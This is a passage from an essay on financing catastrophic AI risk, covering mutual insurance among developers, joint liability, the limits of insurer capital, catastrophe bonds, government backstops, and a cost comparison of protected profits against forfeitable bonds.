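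*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer in which developers would review each other's incidents and share safety research. A proposal in *Lawfare* would make developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't pay. Under either plan, a developer would have a financial reason to check on its rivals. A careful developer would still pay for others' mistakes, so the mutual would need to charge careless members more.

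### Disasters that insurers can't cover

Even the $20 billion that insurers might cover for one company is only 0.4 percent of a $5 trillion disaster. Such a disaster would cost more than four times the roughly $1.1 trillion that all American property and casualty insurers hold beyond what they owe. Trout (2026) adds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters that people fear most from AI, and that some large insurers have begun to exclude AI risks altogether.

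Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* argues that large developers mostly don't need outside insurance and know far more about their risks than an insurer could. If so, an insurer might not notice when a developer became careless. Trout replies that insurers have learned to charge more for uncertain risks and that regulators make them plan for rare losses. But the European rule Trout cites requires insurers to hold enough capital for foreseeable losses in 199 years out of 200, so they could comply without holding enough for a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000.

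Catastrophe bonds could provide some of the money to cover losses. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, think the bonds could also push developers to adopt tougher safety standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments may have to cover some of the largest losses. The American government already backs insurance against terrorism and has backed nuclear insurance, but it charged roughly flat rates for both, repeating the mistake of early deposit insurance.

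### What each approach costs

The same condition allows a rough comparison between protecting a developer's profits and making it post a bond. Suppose a government wants the owners to expect to lose another $100 billion if a disaster happens.

| Yearly cost | A disaster always ends the business | A disaster ends it one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Protected profits, paid by customers | $10 billion | $50 billion |
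| Forfeitable bond, paid by owners | $15 billion | $6.8 billion |

At a discount rate of 10 percent, a protected profit of $10 billion a year adds $100 billion to the value of the franchise. If the owners would probably keep the franchise after a disaster, they need five times as much protected profit to have the same reason for care. To give them that reason, the bond has to be $250 billion if a disaster always ends the business, or $114 billion if they would probably keep it. Both figures assume that the bond money costs the owners 6 percent a year. The first is larger because this cost lowers the value of a franchise they would be sure to lose, which leaves them with less at stake.

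Society loses less than these sums, because much of the money only moves from one group to another. The real loss from protection is that some customers go without the product and new firms never start, much as lending slowed in American towns where it cost more to open a bank. Protection can also make winning the race more profitable, which offsets some of the added caution. A bond doesn't make winning more profitable in itself, but a fixed requirement of $114 billion would keep out almost every new developer and so protect the largest ones anyway. A government could reduce this problem by requiring smaller bonds for less dangerous models.

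Insurance needs much less money up front. If the yearly chance of a claim were 0.5 percent, $20 billion of cover would cost about $100 million a year before the insurer's expenses, compared with $1.2 billion for keeping the same sum in safe assets. But settling claims through the courts is expensive. Shavell cites a 2002 survey in which American victims received 42 percent of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers.
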